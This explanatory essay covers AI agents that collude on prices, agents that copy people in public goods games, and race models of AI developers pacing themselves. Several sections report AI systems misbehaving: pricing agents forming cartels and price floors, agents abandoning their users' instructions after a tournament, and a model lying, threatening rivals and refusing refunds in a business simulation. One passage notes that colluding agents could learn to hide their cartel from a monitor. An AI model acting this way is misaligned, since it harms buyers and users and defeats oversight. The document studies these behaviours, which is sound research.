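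The remedies for a social dilemma would all help these sellers keep prices high. Sellers trained on their summed profits would charge 19, reciprocal sellers would punish price cuts, and a contract could fine whoever undercuts. This kind of cooperation is collusion, because it comes at the expense of people outside the group. One of the four games in *CoopEval* had this structure, so some of the cooperation that contracts achieved in that paper protected sellers against price cuts.

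In the example, collusion only moves money from buyers to sellers, but collusion usually destroys some value as well. If half the buyers valued the good at 13 instead of 20, they would buy at a price of 11 but not at 19. Raising the price from 11 to 19 would then reduce the total gain to buyers and sellers from 650 to 500.

### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Pricing software can learn to collude without anyone instructing it to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which a Q-learning program set each firm's price. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous period's prices, and learned from its own firm's profit. The programs could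 communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit at the one-round Nash equilibrium and π_M is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopolist. In the example, with total profits of 100 and 900 as the two reference points, a price of 17 gives Δ = (700 − 100) / (900 − 100) = 0.75. Two Q-learning programs reached between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, Δ was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

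High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested for collusion by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money more than 95% of the time. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

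These self-interested learners discovered reciprocity on their own, which ordinary learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually fail to do. However, with mid-range settings, a pair took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, and few firms would tolerate experimental prices for that long.

The result also depends on the algorithm and the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale, as in the example. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Two of the three exceptions involved the algorithm UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played a copy of itself.

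### Language models as sellers

Language models come already trained, so a firm can use one without a long period of bad prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pairs of them in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The researchers told each model in plain words to maximise long-term profit, but didn't mention retaliation or price wars. Each model saw past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. The pairs quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. A revision from August 2026 reports similar results with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and in markets where the firms used different pricing agents.

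Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both versions led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level and made the models write more in their reasoning about avoiding price wars.

To test whether reasoning about price wars raised prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. A firm could produce this behaviour unintentionally, since telling a model to focus on long-term profit is an ordinary instruction.

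Larger groups of agents colluded in experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026. Three to eight agents sold a good that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

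Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The price floors clearly are, but the matching prices are harder to judge, because sellers with equal costs also end up with identical prices when they compete fiercely, and Anthropic gives no price levels. Calvano and colleagues collected the kind of evidence that is missing here, including how far prices stood above the competitive level and what happened to an agent that cut them.

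The way a company connects a model to its market can also affect whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements. In one, the model received the raw record of recent periods, including its rival's prices, and posted a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even though the cheaper seller took every sale. In the other, the model received a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. Two of these agents gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level, apparently because each failed attempt at a high price led the model to try lower ones.

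Some mixed pairs settled into a third pattern. An agent of the first kind would set a very high price, and a rival that couldn't see that price would learn to sell profitably just below it. The first agent occasionally dropped its price to take some sales, then raised it again. Prices can stay above cost this way without the sellers ever charging the same amount, so an investigator who looked only for matching prices would miss the pattern. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they argue that an auditor has to examine the whole arrangement, not just the prompt and the model.

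There may be less collusion in real markets than between copies of one agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient seller cares more about the immediate gain from undercutting. But sellers can harm buyers without fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several product markets between them without exchanging messages.

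### Agents that copy people

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) studies what happens when AI agents join people in a public goods game. Players in groups of five can contribute coins to a common fund, which multiplies them by r. The group gains whenever r is above 1, but contributing pays for an individual only when r is at least 5.

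The "people" were 1,024 simulated players, each with a fixed probability of contributing. Players that earned more were more likely to pass this probability on to the next generation, sometimes with a random change. Hintze and Adami ran the process for 10,000 generations, and repeated it 100 times when they tested the first policy. They replaced a share ρ of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three policies:

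1. **Agents always contribute.** The players contributed no more than before, and the threshold stayed at 5. A player receives its share of the agents' coins whether or not it adds one of its own, so the extra coins don't change its choice.
2. **Players control the agents.** The players set nearby agents to contribute and, below the same threshold, kept their own coins.
3. **Agents copy the player.** A player that contributes now brings in its copiers' coins as well.

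Under the third policy, contributing returns r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so it pays when

r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are copiers, to about 1.67 if half are, and to 1 if all are, at which point the dilemma disappears. The simulated players behaved as this formula predicts.

The model leaves out losses to the agents' owners. Only the central player's score affects which strategies spread, so the model treats an agent's coin as a loss to nobody. Hintze and Adami illustrate the second policy with a self-driving car that gives way to a merging driver, and note that the merging driver loses nothing from the wait. The car's passenger does lose time, so a policy that seems to burden nobody in the simulation could burden people like that passenger.

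The copying is also unrealistically accurate, and real people don't choose by payoff alone. No human played the game, although Michigan State University's announcement of the journal version, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), has a subtitle about AI agents overriding "natural human greed". A separate experiment, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, put 1,152 people in social dilemmas where they could talk to their partner first. It compared selfish, cooperative and fair language model agents, and only the fair ones drew as much cooperation from people as people gave each other. That fits the failure of the first policy, though the games were different.

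Copying can also hurt buyers, as in the market with two sellers. Suppose one seller's agent instantly matches any price cut. Its rival, which earns 450 at a price of 19, would then earn 400 by dropping to 18, instead of the 800 it would earn if the cut went unmatched. The rival therefore leaves its price at 19. The same rule that saves the common fund keeps the price high. An observer who watched only the two agents would see successful reciprocity in both cases, and would have to look at the buyers to tell them apart.

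### Telling cooperation from collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on cooperation among AI systems, treats avoiding harmful cooperation as a central difficulty for training. Its research strategist Will Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that developers have to get agents to cooperate without colluding or coming into conflict, and that each way of training them risks a different failure. Agents trained to work for a group may defer to it too readily. Agents rewarded for their individual contribution to a team may free-ride or claim credit for others' work. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit each other and their customers.

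The concern extends beyond prices. Anderson describes agents under test that cooperated in unauthorised activity. Cooperation can also harm the agents' own users, as when Claude agents settled a dispute by tournament and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

Including affected outsiders in the objective may not protect them if their weight is too low. Suppose a designer trains the two sellers on their joint profit plus the buyers' gain multiplied by a weight a. Raising the price by 1 gives the sellers 100 and takes 100 from the buyers, so the objective rises by 100(1 − a). The sellers therefore still prefer a price of 19 to 11 whenever a is below 1. When a is exactly 1, the total is 1,000 at either price, so the sellers have no reason to choose the lower one.

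A different welfare function would determine the price, but only after the designer decides who counts as a party. If the sellers are one party and the buyers another, the Nash product is highest at a price of 15, where each side gains 500. If all 102 people count separately, it is highest at about 10.20, where every buyer and every seller gains about 9.80. Both calculations require knowing what the good costs and what it is worth to each buyer, but sellers see only who buys at a given price. The designer would also need a list of everyone affected, including people who never trade, such as the neighbours of a farm that uses a dangerous pesticide.

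Another approach is to train agents to cooperate only when it doesn't harm outsiders. The agents then have to recognise when it would, and they can't practise this in standard training games such as Cleanup, which contain no outsiders. A better test would use two games with the same payoffs for the agents, but only one in which cooperation harms a third party. Researchers would record the third party's payoff in both games and check that the agents cooperate in the harmless one and compete in the other.

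Training can also have unwanted effects beyond the tasks it was meant for. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer that tests for collusion can therefore sometimes remove it. Anderson doubts that using a second model to monitor for collusion and penalise it would be enough, since agents that profit from a cartel could learn to hide it.

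Regulators can instead try to preserve competition whatever the agents' objectives are. Closing private channels between agents is an easy first step, although the agents studied by Fish and colleagues kept prices high without one. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so it has trouble with such cases. To act on the prices themselves, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which depends on costs that firms have good reason to overstate.

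Pricing software is easier to test than human managers. A regulator with access to the pricing agent and the system around it could rerun the market, force a price cut and see whether the other agents punish the cut. Punishment would be stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone, and the test would not require knowing anyone's costs.

A regulator also has to decide which kinds of competition to protect. Competition over price helps the buyers in the example. But El and Zou's models competed to write more persuasive sales pitches, and after training they usually misrepresented their products more often. Someone would have to compare the sellers' claims with the products to catch this, because checking prices would not.

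## Could these methods restrain a race between AI developers?

A race between AI developers can harm people who have no part in it, and the developers may all prefer a slower pace that none will adopt alone. Work on cooperative agents could help in three ways. Companies could release agents that cooperate, which would make competition between their owners less harmful. Several developers could share control of one system built on a joint objective, instead of each building its own. Or companies could apply lessons from the games, such as the value of reciprocity, to agreements among themselves.

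Only cooperative agents and a shared system would use the training objectives directly. Companies aren't trained by reinforcement learning, so they can base an agreement on an idea from the experiments but can't rely on getting the same results.

Cooperative agents would change how AI products interact after release. They could prevent a failed negotiation between two customers, but developers would still gain just as much from releasing a more capable model first. A shared system would go further, because its owners would have no reason to race each other. Critch's theorem describes the efficient policies for such a system, but the developers would still have to agree on the starting weights, stop building rival systems and prove that they had stopped, and a developer outside the arrangement could keep racing.

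### Why more rivals and more information can reduce caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

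Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, but this limit is low when the lead is small relative to e.

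More teams make a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a precaution level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. At μ/(ne), slightly weaker precautions would improve a team's chance of winning, but the added risk of disaster would cancel out the benefit.

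The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Teams | No team knows the capabilities | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Information helps when it reveals a large lead, since the leader can then be careful without losing the race. But small gaps are more common than large ones, and two teams that know they are nearly level give up almost all their precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams and enmity matter most when risk-taking counts for more than skill (a small μ).

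Enmity (e) is the reverse of a prosocial weight. If each team values the other's safe success half as much as its own (e = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 0 when neither team knows the teams' capabilities, and from 67% to 42% when both teams know them. A binding promise that the winner will give the loser a third of its gains could have the same effect on selfish teams, because the loser would get half as much as the winner kept. Equal shares in a single system would reduce e to 0, so neither team would have a reason to cut precautions.

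The model fits any technology that meets two conditions given in EA Forum's *AI race*: the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, and teams can move faster by relaxing their precautions. The model's main simplification is that each team chooses a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do.

### People in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival over several rounds. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. The table gives a player's payoff for the round.

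| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe (1 step forward)** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe (1.5 steps forward)** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

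In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe average about 27. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against someone who always chooses Safe averages about 103, because that one choice wins the whole prize with only a 7% chance of losing it. As in a price war, each player gains by choosing Unsafe slightly more often than the rival, and both lose if this continues. With a maximum risk of 10%, though, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 each, so they are no worse off than if both had always chosen Safe.

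Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

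The other findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing these results. The clearest is that people tended to follow a rival's Unsafe choice with their own. How strong this tendency was depends on the statistical model:

- In a simple model, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4. For someone who would otherwise do so half the time, that is a rise to 70%.
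- In a model that lets the effect vary with the player's own last choice and position, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 for a player who had just chosen Safe in a roughly even race.
- In the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, the factor was only 1.3, a rise from 50% to 57%, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

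The registered model lets each pair of players have its own general tendency to choose Unsafe. Some of the larger estimates may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players responding to each other.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and that result was statistically significant only when the model also included each player's first choice. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident at an AI company could hurt many others.

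### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran this race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They kept the prize of 100, the minimum of five rounds and the 20% chance that the race ends after the fifth round and each later one. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven models, the figure ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano.

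A model whose average was close to the human average did not necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues used a program to sort players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players' records fell into all eleven. Claude Opus 5's fell into only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records matched none of the patterns, even though its average was the closest to the human average.

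The models also responded to different things. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 chose next, but it was a weak predictor for GPT-5-nano, which responded more to the gap between the players. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, using six versions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious executive to the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let a model make such decisions, a sentence in the prompt could outweigh any caution the model had learned in training.

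It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven models. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and an expected payoff 17% of the time.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The race model would instead predict a steady rise, but this is a poor test of that prediction because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

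### When companies would pace themselves

The risk of a disaster that ended every company's profits would give each company a selfish reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, calculate when that reason is strong enough to make them do so. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

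A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's technology advances. Suppose that at full speed α is 0.5 a year and β is 0.3, and that a firm that paces itself to do safety research advances at half speed (g = 0.5). Profits then grow at 0.2 a year if both firms race and 0.1 if both pace themselves. Racing is therefore more profitable for both firms than pacing if the disaster rate is below 0.1 a year.

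A firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it loses 0.25 a year of its own growth and the rival's progress still hurts it. It will do this only if the disaster rate is above 0.25. The two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, and they divide the possibilities into three ranges:

| Disaster rate when technology is ahead of safety | What the firms do in equilibrium |
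|---|---|
| Below 0.10 a year | Race |
| 0.10 to 0.25 a year | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 a year | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

These numbers are based on a constant risk whenever technology is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh also cover risks that grow with the size of that lead.

The middle range resembles a Stag Hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gets only a short period of safety in return. The firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger strategy, which punishes any defection with permanent racing. Faster safety research also helps. If g rises to 0.8, the thresholds in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.10.

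Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms may not reach it from their current position. If technology is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would slow its growth and its existing models would stay dangerous until safety research caught up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a model, one firm could race in secret and build a lead before the other responded. In the example, with future profits discounted at 0.3 a year and a disaster rate of 0.15, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is shorter than about 1.8 years. At a disaster rate of 0.11, the limit is about four months. If the disaster rate is above the upper threshold, they can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator follow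 their internal work.

Information about rivals therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In the model by Armstrong and co-authors, teams choose only once, so a leader that knows a rival's capability can see how few precautions it can take before losing its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees a rival speed up can punish it. Real developers can also respond to each other, which strengthens the case for openness, but only if they would otherwise be willing to pace themselves.

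The disaster rate is the hardest part of the model to apply because nobody knows it. A firm that believes it is 0.05 will want to race even if its rival believes it is 0.20. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits, so a pace that suits them could still be too fast for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about losses beyond their own.

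### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

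An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and the error rate halves when safety data doubles. Each agency then buys about 53% more safety data than would maximise total profit. But it buys about 17% less than it would with only one competitor, because stronger competition leaves it with less business to protect.

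The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may spend too little on safety. Together, the agencies would pay for more safety work, but they negotiate separately.

This result is compatible with the race models. The developers in a race correspond to Tsoy's provider, not to the travel agencies, and the main model has only one provider. The model also covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. A developer's customers may demand a chatbot that does not embarrass them, yet have little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone.

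### The developer that goes first

Selfish agents can exploit agents that cooperate unconditionally. If only one developer releases generous agents, it may therefore lose customers, and those agents could disappear from the market before anyone copies them.

Reciprocal agents reduce this problem. Suppose agents meet for ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Two agents that play tit-for-tat get 30 points each, and two that always defect get 10 each. When one of each kind meets, the tit-for-tat agent gets 9 and the defector gets 14. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average once more than one in 17 opponents play it. A developer with a small share of the market could reach that level. In a market of only defectors and agents that always cooperate, the cooperators earn less whatever their share. The same is true of tit-for-tat agents if agents meet for only one round.

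In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about unconditional cooperators. They review models and experiments in which a small share of agents that always cooperate stabilised cooperation in a whole population. But they add that this effect depends on how strongly success determines which strategies spread, and that the models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them. The company that supplies generous agents bears the cost, even if a few of them improve the whole market.

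Customer demand could reward cooperative products if conflict harms the customers themselves. A delivery company, for example, would want vehicles that don't block each other at junctions. Demand is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A buyer whose agent gets a lower price by bluffing has no reason to ask for a more honest agent.

Common standards would remove the disadvantage of going first, because every developer would have to meet them at the same time. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces investment in safety, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model assumes perfect enforcement. A standard for cooperative behaviour would be harder to enforce than one for accuracy, and would need to exclude collusion. It would also do little to restrain developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

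All of these replies depend on verification. A customer or rival can't see what objective a developer used. A developer could also pass a test and then retrain its agent, so testers would need continuing access to the version in use. To verify a promise about the speed of development, they would also need to see the developer's unreleased models.

### Pacing proposals since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

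The proposal had three parts: independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the evaluators would shorten the delay before one company learns that another has sped up. Their presence alone would not slow either company, and expressing support for pacing does not commit a company to any particular speed.

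Critics object that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. The objection has some force, because an agreement between competitors to slow down can look much like an agreement to keep prices high. Unlike a price-fixing agreement, however, an agreement to slow development could still let companies compete on the price and quality of their existing models. Evaluators who checked only each company's pace of development would not notice if that competition had stopped.
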